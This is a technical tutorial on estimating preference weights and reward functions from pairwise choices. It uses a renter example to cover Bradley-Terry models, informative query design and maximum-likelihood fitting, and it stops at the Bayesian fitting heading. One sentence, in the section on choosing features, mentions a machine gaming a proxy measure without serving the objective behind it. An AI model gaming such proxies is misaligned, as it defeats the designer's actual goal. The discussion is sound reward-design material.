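# Inferring Preference Weights from Choices, and Reward Functions from Stated Feature Preferences

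## Choices, features and weights: the two assumptions

Inferring preference weights is a statistical problem in psychology, economics and computer science. A person chooses between options that differ in several ways, and a statistician uses the choices to estimate how much each difference mattered to the person. The statistician can then use the estimates to predict the person's next choice, or to set the goal for a machine that acts on the person's behalf.

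Suppose a renter choosing a flat cares about rent, commute and size. These are features, meaning measured properties on which flats differ. Flat A costs $1,200 a month, is 20 minutes from work and has 50 square metres of space. Flat B costs $1,000 a month, is 40 minutes from work and has 40 square metres.

| Feature | Flat A | Flat B | A minus B | Renter's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent (units of $100 a month) | 12 | 10 | 2 | −1 |
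| Commute (units of 10 minutes) | 2 | 4 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Size (units of 10 square metres) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last column shows the truth about this imaginary renter. In practice, the statistician doesn't have that column, and the difficulty is in recovering it. Most attempts rest on two assumptions: linear utility, which describes how features add up to a value, and the Bradley-Terry model, which describes how values lead to choices.

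### Linear utility

Under linear utility, the value of an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. A weight is the change in value when the feature rises by one unit. Flat A is worth (−1 × 12) + (−0.5 × 2) + (0.8 × 5) = −9, and flat B comes to −8.8. The negative totals mean nothing in themselves, since only the gap between two flats matters. That gap comes straight from the feature difference, the list of A's features minus B's, which here is (2, −2, 1):

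v(A) − v(B) = (−1 × 2) + (−0.5 × −2) + (0.8 × 1) = −0.2

So the renter slightly prefers B.

Weights are easiest to read as trade-offs. One unit of commute reduces value for the renter half as much as one unit of rent, so 10 minutes less travel is worth $50 a month. By the same division, 10 extra square metres are worth $80. The lecture slides of NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* define willingness to pay as this ratio of coefficients. Flat A saves 20 minutes, worth $100, and adds 10 square metres, worth $80, so it offers $180 of benefit for $200 of extra rent. If its rent were $20 lower, the renter would be indifferent between the two flats.

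*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats linear utility as standard in theoretical work on learning from human feedback, and points out that an outcome's value has to be linear only in the features the analyst picked, not in its raw properties. If the step from 20 to 30 square metres matters more than the step from 90 to 100, the analyst can use the logarithm of size as the feature and keep the weighted sum. Linear utility still rules out any interaction or curvature that the feature list leaves out.

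### The Bradley-Terry model

A renter who always took the better flat would take B every time. People are not like that, especially when two options are close, and a model that allowed no slips would break down at the first inconsistent answer. The Bradley-Terry model replaces certainty with a probability. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their values, which is the same as

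P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B))))

With a value difference of −0.2, the renter chooses flat A 45% of the time. This rises to 50% at a difference of 0, 73% at 1, and 95% at 3. The choice goes from nearly random to nearly certain as the gap in value grows. How fast this happens depends on the scale, a number that multiplies all value differences and is set to 1 in this example.

The older form of the model gives each option a positive strength, and the probability of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two forms are equivalent, with each option's value equal to the logarithm of its strength. The older form contains no features, so the analyst estimates a separate strength for each flat.

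Linear utility reduces the number of values to estimate. With 100 flats, there are 4,950 possible pairs, each with its own probability to estimate if there is no model. Bradley-Terry alone reduces these to 99 free values (not 100, because adding a constant to every value changes nothing). Adding linear utility reduces them to three weights. These weights can also be used to make predictions about a new flat that no one has yet compared with anything.

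Putting the weighted sum into the formula gives

log-odds of choosing A over B = (w₁ × rent difference) + (w₂ × commute difference) + (w₃ × size difference)

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. The outcome is whether the person chose A, the predictors are the feature differences, and the regression coefficients are the preference weights. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) specify the same model for choices between moral dilemmas and between films, but their features are the 4,096 numbers a language model uses to encode each option.

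A textbook regression normally includes an intercept, a constant added to the sum, but this model has to omit it. Two identical flats have a feature difference of zero, so the chance of choosing either should be 50%. Swapping the labels A and B should also turn a 45% chance into a 55% chance and change nothing else. An intercept breaks both conditions. Suppose the flat at the top of the page gets a bonus of 0.3. The renter then picks flat A 52% of the time when A is on top and 38% of the time when B is, although neither flat has changed. Analysts sometimes want to capture this effect. Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes a term of this kind, an "order" effect, as a standard addition for the advantage of playing white in chess. The term measures the effect of the presentation rather than the person's taste for any feature.

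### Where the randomness comes from

The formula gives a 45% chance but doesn't explain what happens the other 55% of the time. Several explanations lead to the same formula, and what the percentage means depends on the explanation.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each time a person looks at an option, they perceive its true value plus an error, and they choose whichever option seems better at that moment. This is a random utility model, and the distribution of the errors determines the formula for the choice probabilities. Thurstone used normally distributed errors, which give the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Independent errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, give the Bradley-Terry model.

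The proof is short. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states it for any number of options; for two it runs as follows. The density of A's perceived value at a point x is exp(v(A)) · exp(−x) · exp(−exp(v(A) − x)). The chance that B's perceived value falls below x is exp(−exp(v(B) − x)). Multiply them, and write S for exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B)):

exp(v(A)) · exp(−x) · exp(−S · exp(−x))

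Integrating this over all x gives exp(v(A)) / S, because the part that depends on x integrates to 1/S. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(v(A)) gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

Hamilton and colleagues report a justification for Gumbel errors from 1967, when Thompson and Singh modelled a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. The errors come out normal if the sensation is the average of the stimuli, and Gumbel, for many common kinds of stimulus, if it is the largest of them. This is a motivation more than evidence, but the choice of distribution makes little difference in practice. Hamilton and colleagues add that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. For the two flats, normal errors with the same spread would put the chance of choosing A at 45.6% instead of 45.0%.

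Economists adopted the mathematics but interpreted the randomness differently. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, observed that one person drawing a fresh error at each choice is formally equivalent to an analyst drawing people at random from a population whose tastes differ but stay fixed. On Thurstone's reading, one renter who faced the same two flats a hundred times would choose A about 45 times, whereas on the economists' reading, 45 of a hundred renters who look alike to the analyst choose A, and each would make the same choice every time. An analyst with only one choice per person cannot tell which reading is right, yet the two have quite different implications for a machine meant to serve one particular renter.

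McFadden tested the population version on a large scale. Using household surveys from 1972 and 1973, McFadden's team forecast that BART, the new electric railway around San Francisco, would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the team had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus, so the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons. Errors in individual weights can cancel in a total, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the weights are correct.

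Two other derivations of the Bradley-Terry formula don't assume perceptual error. In the first, the chooser picks the probability of taking A that maximises expected value plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The formula gives this probability, and Kang shows that no record of behaviour can distinguish such a chooser from one with suitably scaled Gumbel errors. The second derivation doesn't require a chooser. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the formula holds whenever someone builds a data set by drawing the winner of each pair from one pool and the loser, independently, from another. An option's value is then the logarithm of how common it is among winners relative to losers. These values describe the two pools, so they describe a person's taste only if the pools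 do.

### Luce's axiom and larger sets of options

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming anything about errors, starting from a consistency requirement on choice probabilities. Under this requirement, known as Luce's choice axiom, removing options from a list only rescales the probabilities of those that remain. For example, the probability of picking flat A from a shortened list is its probability on the original list divided by the total original probability of all the flats still on the list.

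Let each option's strength be the probability of picking it from the full list. By the axiom, the probability of picking A from any shorter list is then A's strength divided by the sum of the strengths on that list. When the list has two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

For lists of three or more options, the axiom implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. If the list gains a flat C, identical to B and in the same building, the odds of A against B must stay at 0.82 to 1, so A's share falls from 45% to 29%, while B and C take 35.5% each. But most renters would probably treat B and C as one option, so A's share should stay at about 45%. Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960.

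This problem cannot arise when each choice is between two options, but a related restriction remains. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If the odds of A over B are 0.82 and the odds of B over a flat D are 2, the odds of A over D must be 1.64, a 62% chance of choosing A. The renter may never have seen A and D as a pair, and the renter's choices can contradict this prediction.

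### From chess to reward learning

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 (some bibliographies say 1928) to rate chess players who had not all played each other equally often, and tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman, Zermelo simply asserted the formula, and the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, and it was named after them. Luce supplied the axiom in 1959. In 1974 McFadden's conditional logit model connected the formula to measured features and to consumer theory, which turned a method for ranking items into a method for estimating weights. In machine learning, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons in 2017. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026)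 describes how the same formula is now used to train language models on pairs of responses to one prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that learning a reward from comparisons is maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model in which the options are stretches of behaviour.

### Reward functions and the two sources of evidence

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes for a machine to maximise. A linear reward function is a weighted sum of features, so for the renter it has the same form as the utility: −1 × rent − 0.5 × commute + 0.8 × size. In the choice model, the renter takes flat B 55% of the time, but software that maximises the reward takes B every time because it uses the same values without the noise. An error in a weight that would shift a predicted probability by only a few percentage points can therefore reverse the software's choice.

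A model can also make one of the two assumptions without the other. In the reward models that Fang and colleagues describe, the value of a response can be any function that a neural network can learn, but choices still follow from values by the Bradley-Terry model.

Evidence about the weights comes from choices and statements. Inferred weights are those a statistician estimates from a person's choices, whether between imaginary flats or in leases actually signed. Stated weights are those the person reports, as when a renter says that rent matters most or that ten minutes of travel is worth $50 a month.

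Choices and stated preferences have complementary strengths and weaknesses. A choice reflects how a person weighs all the features together, but it doesn't show which differences between the options mattered. If a renter takes B, that choice alone can't show whether they wanted the lower rent or the longer commute. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet, but a Bradley-Terry model that includes both features does not favour either explanation from this choice alone. A statement can be about one specific feature, but the person has to know how much weight they give that feature and express it in a form that someone can convert into a number.

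Choices and stated preferences can be used together. In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, 450 participants judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. After each choice, a screen listed in plain words what the model would infer from it, and participants could keep or correct each inference. The corrections moved the estimated weights towards what participants had said, which could improve predictions of choices not used in the fitting.

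## Choosing the features and the comparisons to ask about

The renter example started with three given features. A real project usually starts with a vaguer goal, such as "find me a good flat", and someone has to decide what to measure before a statistician can estimate any weights.

### From a vague aim to a list of features

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) suggest that designers choose features by listing every objective that comes to mind and asking why each one matters, until the answers reach nothing more basic. In their driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both serve a shorter journey, while "avoid tolls" serves a lower cost. A renter who wants to live near a station and away from the ring road may want both for a short commute, but the second wish could also be about noise, so it's worth asking why.

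The designer then looks for something measurable that captures each basic objective. Shi and Knox call this an outcome variable, and it becomes a candidate feature. Journey time is easy to measure, but collisions are harder, so Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk as a proxy. If a machine could improve a proxy without serving the objective behind it, they advise adding more proxies, so that gaming all of them at once would require roughly the behaviour the designer wanted.

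This tends to produce too many variables, so the last step drops those that others make redundant. The designer draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and estimates the effort needed to measure each variable. A variable is covered if it is kept, or if it has causes and all of them are covered. The aim is to cover everything the designer cares about with the least total effort, and Shi and Knox prove that standard network-flow algorithms can quickly find which variables to keep. Suppose commute time depends only on distance to the office and how often trains run. If looking up each of those takes 1 unit of effort and timing the journey takes 3, the designer should keep distance and train frequency. If timing the journey takes only 1, the designer should keep commute time instead.

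The rule requires a known causal diagram. It also fits awkwardly with linear utility, because distance and train frequency can determine the commute even if the commute isn't a weighted sum of them. For example, going from two trains an hour to four cuts the average wait by 7.5 minutes, but going from ten to twelve cuts it by only 30 seconds. A designer who makes this substitution would have to transform the frequency first. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so the procedure remains untested.

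### What a missing feature does to the other weights

Suppose the designer leaves out size. Larger flats usually cost more, so assume each extra $100 of rent comes with 5 extra square metres on average, regardless of the commute. The renter's liking for space then looks like tolerance of high rent. Those 5 square metres are half a unit of size, worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the apparent weight on rent moves from −1 to −0.6.

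Ordinary regression has the same problem, but in logistic regression the omission also shrinks the weights. Rent predicts only part of the variation in size, and the rest still affects the renter's choices. *Logistic regression models for aggregated data* (2019) derives the effect by treating the omitted terms as part of the model's error. Because the model fixes the spread of its errors, the extra noise makes the weights smaller. If the unpredicted part of size has a standard deviation of 20 square metres, every weight shrinks by about a quarter, to roughly −0.45 for rent and −0.38 for commute.

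The shrinkage cancels out of trade-offs because it scales all the weights by the same factor, but the bias from correlation doesn't. The renter would pay $50 a month to save 10 minutes. The model without size gives 0.5/0.6 of $100, or $83, so software using that figure would pay $70 a month for the same saving, which the renter would turn down at that price.

In ordinary regression, omitting a feature that is unrelated to the others doesn't bias their weights. Lee (1980), in *Specification Error in Multinomial Logit Models*, showed that the same omission does bias the weights in choice models. The bias disappears if the omitted and included features are independent among people who made the same choice.

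Including every measurable feature is also risky. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that rewards learned from preferences failed to produce the desired behaviour on three benchmark tasks, and examined irrelevant "distractor" features as one of the causes. With thirty answers and twenty features, some irrelevant feature will probably correlate with the choices by chance.

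### What makes a comparison informative

Once the features are fixed, the next decision is which pairs to show. Some pairs provide far more information than others, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a formula for how much.

Let x be the feature difference, w the weights, and p the probability of choosing A. Let y be 1 if the person chooses A and 0 if they choose B. The log-likelihood of the weights after one answer is

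y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A small change in a weight changes p by p(1 − p) times the matching entry of x. The slope of the log-likelihood therefore simplifies to (y − p)x. Differentiating once more gives −p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Here xxᵀ is the outer product of x with itself, a table of every entry multiplied by every entry. This second derivative measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak, and the sharper the fall, the fewer weights fit the answers about equally well. Reversing the sign and adding up over all comparisons gives the Fisher information matrix:

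I = Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this matrix to choose which pairs of language-model responses people should label. With many answers, its inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors. For flats A and B, x is (2, −2, 1) and p is 0.45, which gives

| | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
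| Rent | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.50 |
| Commute | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Size | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

Now suppose one flat is better on every feature. It costs $800, is 20 minutes from work and has 60 square metres, while the other costs $1,200, is 40 minutes away and has 40 square metres. The value difference is 6.6, so the renter takes the better flat 99.9% of the time and p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0014. The feature differences are larger than those between A and B, but the diagonal of the matrix adds up to only 0.03, compared with 2.23 for A and B. Almost any renter would make the same choice, so it rules out almost no preference weights.

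To learn three weights, the statistician needs at least three feature differences, none of which is a combination of the others. A hundred questions with feature differences proportional to (2, −2, 1) would reveal only one number, the weighted sum for that combination, even if every question were a near-tie, where p(1 − p) is highest. A renter with weights of −2, −0.5 and 2.8 would answer all of them with the same probabilities as ours, yet would pay $140 for 10 extra square metres instead of $80.

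Even a varied set of exact ties can't determine the scale of the weights, because 50–50 splits fit our renter, a renter with weights twice as large, and someone tossing a coin equally well. The comparisons must therefore include pairs with a clearer favourite. For two flats that differ only in rent, the information about the rent weight is the squared rent difference, in hundreds of dollars, times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the renter takes the cheaper flat. This is 0.0025 for a gap of $10, about 0.2 for $100, and 0.09 for $600. It peaks at 0.44 for a gap of about $240, where the renter takes the cheaper flat 92% of the time.

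A statistician can balance these considerations with D-optimal design, which chooses the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the information matrix. This minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. If the pairs leave any direction unexplored, the determinant is zero. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two data sets and three language models. Two rules from classical experimental design, applied to the features in the network's last layer, gave top performance and were among the most stable.

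The formula contains p, which depends on the weights the statistician is trying to find. Statisticians usually plug in the current estimate of the weights, ask, refit and repeat. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes the greedy version, which adds whichever pair raises the determinant most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the design problem to choosing which annotator should answer.

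### Choosing each question from the answers so far

Adaptive questioning is easiest to picture geometrically if the renter always chooses the option their weights favour. Only the direction of the weights then matters, since doubling them all changes no choice. The possible weights form a cone, and each question corresponds to a plane through its tip. Weights on one side of the plane favour A and those on the other favour B, so the renter's answer rules out one side.

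With only rent and commute, the cone is a flat wedge. If the renter dislikes both, the wedge is a 90° corner, and 10 minutes of travel could be worth anything from nothing to an unlimited sum. Offer the renter a flat that is $100 cheaper but 10 minutes further away, a feature difference of (−1, 1). The dividing line is where the two weights are equal, and it cuts the corner into two wedges of 45°. Our renter takes the cheaper flat, so 10 minutes must be worth less than $100. Each further question can halve the remaining angle:

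| Rent saved for 10 more minutes of travel | Choice | Value of 10 minutes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Cheaper flat | $0 to $100 |
| $41 | Shorter commute | $41 to $100 |
| $67 | Cheaper flat | $41 to $67 |
| $53 | Cheaper flat | $41 to $53 |

Shi and Knox extend this to any number of features with cutting-plane methods from optimisation. The algorithm finds a central point in the remaining region and passes the next plane through it, so either answer removes a substantial part of the region. One such point is the analytic centre, which maximises the product of its distances from the walls. The number of questions is of order n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ is n times the radius of the starting region divided by the error the designer will accept. For three features, a radius of 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 300 and the number of questions is about 17 times an unstated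 constant. Making the error ten times smaller adds only about 7 times that constant.

The guarantee assumes correct answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the renter would get the $41 question wrong 48% of the time, and a wrong answer would permanently rule out the true value of $50. Shi and Knox stress that their method never produces conflicting constraints, but that is partly because it never repeats a question, so such an error would go unnoticed.

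In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) allow for mistaken answers by keeping a probability distribution over the weights. An answer lowers the probability of weights that made it unlikely but doesn't rule them out. Their algorithm picks the question with the greatest expected "volume removed", meaning the probability mass lost before the distribution is rescaled to sum to 1. In simulated driving, it learned faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions or didn't construct new ones.

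In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in this criterion. For a question with two options, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared average probabilities of the two answers. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever these probabilities are equal, as they are when the two options are identical. Earlier programs worked because their search usually got stuck before finding this useless optimum.

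Their alternative is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. It equals the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty the person would have when answering. Suppose the renter is equally likely to value 10 minutes at $50 or at $150, with a rent weight of −1 in both cases:

| Choice offered | Chance of the cheaper flat if 10 minutes is worth $50 | The same if it is worth $150 | Volume removed | Information gain |
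|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical flats | 50% (either flat) | 50% (either flat) | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| $100 less, 10 minutes more | 62% | 38% | 0.5 | 0.04 bits |
| $500 less, 50 minutes more | 92% | 8% | 0.5 | 0.61 bits |

All three questions score equally on volume removal. Information gain is highest for the last one, because the two kinds of renter would give different answers and each would be fairly sure. Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in every case. On the simulated tasks, they also compared the resulting behaviour and preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. Under the same framework, questioning should stop when no remaining question is worth more than the time and effort it takes.

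A good starting distribution also reduces the number of questions needed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that has already watched a person demonstrate a task but saw some features demonstrated badly. The algorithm keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the badly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about the badly taught features. In simulation, this improved the learned reward by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with the standard method.

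In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about improved the result further. The test favoured the method, because the researchers had told participants what to want and had given the algorithm the correct list of badly taught features. In simulations with one badly taught feature, the hints helped at first but later made the learned reward worse, because simulated people who attended only to that feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

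### Learning a reward from imagined outcomes

Questions about flats are easy to invent. In robotics or public health, producing two outcomes to compare may mean running a simulation that takes a lot of computation or trying a risky policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method, EARS, that avoids this by comparing lists of feature values that no one has observed.

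Language models playing a stakeholder and a facilitator discuss the task and agree on a small set of measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of restrictions. The models write code for each feature and estimate its range. The program then draws imagined outcomes at random from those ranges. Among pairs that differ in only one or two features, it selects the pair whose ranking varies most across the remaining candidate reward functions. It updates the candidates after each answer and fits a weighted sum of the features at the end.

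The researchers tried EARS on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions for each. They scored a learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The comparison method asked a language model to write a reward function directly from a very detailed description of the goal. Four of the six goals gave these scores:

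| Goal | Direct prompting | EARS, 2,000 noisy simulated answers | EARS, answers from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: health risk | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: critical cases, strictness, policy changes | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: average speed | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last column, the language model answered from the same detailed description. EARS helped most where direct prompting did badly. It was weak on the other traffic goal, which traded speed against safe distances, scoring 0.20 with the detailed description and about zero with a more realistic one. Direct prompting scored 0.27 with the more realistic description.

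The results depended heavily on the feature list. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the raw variables of the insulin simulator, the scores with simulated answers fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. They attribute the drop to questions about redundant variables, which revealed nothing about the goal.

The scores with simulated answers probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. To simulate answers to questions about imagined outcomes, the researchers had to translate the true reward into the new features, and they fitted that translation to the same trajectories they later used for scoring. The language-model answers don't have this problem. But no human answered any of the questions, and 2,000 answers is far more than most people would give.

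### The cost of efficient questions

The information matrix accounts for mistakes on near-ties as long as the scale stays the same across questions. But a bored or confused person may become less consistent when the questions get subtle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models this by multiplying the value difference by an attention factor, and shows that the information in an answer falls with the square of that factor. A renter whose attention factor halves provides a quarter as much information near a tie.

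Very different options can also be hard to compare. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people lose their common ground for comparison when two options are too far apart. Its model treats answers about such pairs as noisier, so its algorithm tends to select pairs that are a moderate distance apart. If this assumption is right, the choice between $500 and 50 minutes gives less information than the 0.61 bits in the table.

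Limiting the number of features that differ between options may help people choose the better one. In a small pilot for *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the estimated scale was 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons that came with a question about which feature mattered. At a value difference of 0.5, those scales correspond to choosing the better option 69% and 94% of the time. The second set of pairs also differed on fewer features, so the pilot can't separate the effect of simpler pairs from the effect of the extra question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use a two-feature limit, but they say they are speculating that it makes answering easier.

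Invented options have an advantage over market data because the designer can break the link between size and rent that distorted the weights earlier. But a renter offered 120 square metres in the city centre for $400 a month may suspect damp or a scam. Their answer then reflects a feature that isn't on the list, and the omitted-feature problem returns. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and shifting the options towards realistic ones. Rounding $41 to $40 barely moves the cut, but a large shift towards realism could restore the correlations found in market data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether people can reason sensibly about impossible outcomes.

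Using a language model to answer the questions avoids fatigue but introduces biases, which the selection of questions can magnify. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's errors may balance out over an ordinary sample of comparisons but not when an algorithm chooses the pairs. A judge that overvalues space in cheap flats and undervalues it in expensive ones could look accurate on average. If the most informative pairs happen to compare cheap flats, the estimated weight on size will be too high.

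## Fitting the weights to the choices

Once the renter has answered the questions, the statistician has a list of feature differences and a record of which flat the renter chose each time. The statistician usually fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

### The log-likelihood and its peak

The model treats the answers as independent, so the log-likelihood of the whole record is a sum over answers:

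ℓ(w) = Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

As before, y is 1 if the renter took A and 0 if they took B, and p is the model's probability of A. Adding up the slopes for the single answers gives the gradient, which lists how fast ℓ changes with each weight:

∇ℓ(w) = Σ (y − p)x

At the peak the gradient is zero, so Σ yx equals Σ px. The commute differences in the comparisons where the renter chose A therefore add up to the total expected under the model.

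The log-likelihood is concave, meaning it never curves upwards. Along any direction u in the space of weights, its second derivative is −Σ p(1 − p)(u·x)², where u·x is the feature difference weighted by u. Each term in the sum is a square times a positive number, so the second derivative is never positive. An algorithm that keeps climbing therefore can't get stuck on a lower peak, and if the feature differences span the space of weights, there is at most one peak. These guarantees don't extend to a reward model built from a neural network.

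### A fit by hand

Suppose the flats differ only in rent and commute, and the renter makes 200 choices between two types of pair:

| Flat A compared with flat B | Feature difference | Renter took A | Log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 dearer, 20 minutes closer | (1, −2) | 50 of 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
| $100 dearer, 40 minutes closer | (1, −4) | 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, here 1/√(100p(1 − p)). With two weights and two observed frequencies, the model can match both exactly:

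w₁ − 2w₂ = 0

w₁ − 4w₂ = 0.99

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2w₂ = −0.99, so the commute weight is about −0.5 and the rent weight is about −1, which match the renter's true weights.

The same equations give the standard errors. The commute weight is half the difference between the two log-odds, so its standard error is √(0.20² + 0.23²)/2, or 0.15. The rent weight is twice the first log-odds minus the second, so its standard error is √((2 × 0.20)² + 0.23²), or 0.46. A 95% interval for the rent weight runs from about −1.9 to −0.1.

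Rent is less certain because the rent difference is $100 in both types of pair. The commute difference varies, so the statistician can estimate its effect from the change in log-odds. To get the rent weight, the statistician has to work out what the renter would do if the commutes were equal, and none of the pairs had equal commutes. On a graph of log-odds against minutes saved, the line goes through 0 at 20 minutes and about 1 at 40. The rent weight is how far the line is below 0 at zero minutes, and a small change in the slope changes that distance a lot. If the second hundred choices had been between flats that differed only by $200 in rent, the standard errors would be about 0.15 for rent and 0.13 for commute.

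The trade-off between the features is more certain than either weight, because the errors in the two weights have a correlation of 0.95 and mostly cancel in the ratio. The estimated value of 10 minutes is $50, with a standard error of about $10. Nearly all of the information about the trade-off comes from the first type of pair, where an even split between $100 and 20 minutes implies that the renter values 10 minutes at $50.

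When there are more types of pair than weights, the model usually can't match every frequency, so a computer has to search for the peak. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the information matrix and adds the result to the weights. If both weights start at zero, the first step on these 200 choices gives −0.92 and −0.46, and the second gives −0.99 and −0.50.

### When the weights run to infinity

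Maximum likelihood can also have no finite solution. The renter's answers to the four adaptive questions in the previous section put the value of 10 minutes between $41 and $53, and any weights that imply a value in that range predict all four answers. Under the renter's true weights of −1 and −0.5, the probability of these four answers is 9%. Multiplying both weights by ten raises it to 34%, and multiplying them by a hundred raises it to 95%. The probability keeps rising towards 100% as the weights grow, so no finite weights maximize it. Statisticians call this separation, because some weight vector separates the chosen options from the rejected ones without error.

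Answers can be separated even when the questions are good enough for the information matrix to cover every direction, as Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*. A single feature can also cause the problem. If the renter chose the flat with a lift whenever only one of the two had one, the weight on lifts goes to infinity, however well the other answers determine the weights on rent and commute.

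Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957 for the older model, which gives each option its own strength. The estimates are finite and unique exactly when, for every split of the options into two groups, each group contains an option that beat one in the other. Linear utility relaxes part of this condition because the options share weights. In the worked example, the two types of pair can involve four different flats, with no comparison linking the pairs. The strength model couldn't place all four flats on one scale, but the linear model recovers both weights. A statistician can check for separation with a linear program before fitting, as Li and Xu do in their simulations.

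### Penalties, priors and fixed lengths

A penalty makes large weights costly. The ridge penalty subtracts λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights from the log-likelihood, which guarantees a finite and unique answer. For the four separated answers, that answer depends heavily on λ:

| Penalty strength λ | Rent weight | Commute weight | Value of 10 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.46 | +0.36 | Negative |
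| 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.03 | $2 |
| 0.01 | −7.1 | −2.9 | $41 |

At λ = 1, the fit implies that the renter likes commuting, because the renter accepted a longer commute for lower rent in three of the four answers and the strong penalty keeps the rent weight too small to account for all three. Li and Xu note that, in general, when answers are separated, the size of the estimate in the runaway direction depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters much less with more data. On the 200 choices, even λ = 1 gives weights of −0.80 and −0.44, equivalent to $55 for 10 minutes.

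The result also depends on the units. If the statistician recorded rent in dollars instead of hundreds of dollars, the rent weight would be a hundred times smaller and the penalty would hardly affect it.

A prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any answers come in. The ridge estimate is the most probable set of weights given the answers, under a prior that gives each weight an independent bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/λ. Under this prior, a renter is as likely to enjoy commuting as to dislike it. The statistician could choose a prior that favours negative weights on rent and commute, but with only four answers, the signs of the estimated weights would then come largely from the prior.

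Firth's correction has no λ to choose. It adds half the logarithm of the information matrix's determinant to the log-likelihood, and this term falls without limit as the weights grow. According to Li and Xu, the estimates stay finite under separation, but the function to maximise may no longer be concave. The correction is equivalent to a prior that depends on which questions the statistician asked, which is an odd property for a prior on someone's tastes.

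Another remedy is to fix the length of the weight vector, meaning the square root of the sum of squared weights. If the scale is also fixed at 1, this assumes that the statistician already knows how consistent the renter is. A length of 1 is close to the true value of 1.12, but on the four separated answers it gives −0.93 for rent and +0.36 for commute, which again has the wrong sign. If the statistician fixes the length but estimates the scale, the estimated scale goes to infinity.

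### Bayesian fitting

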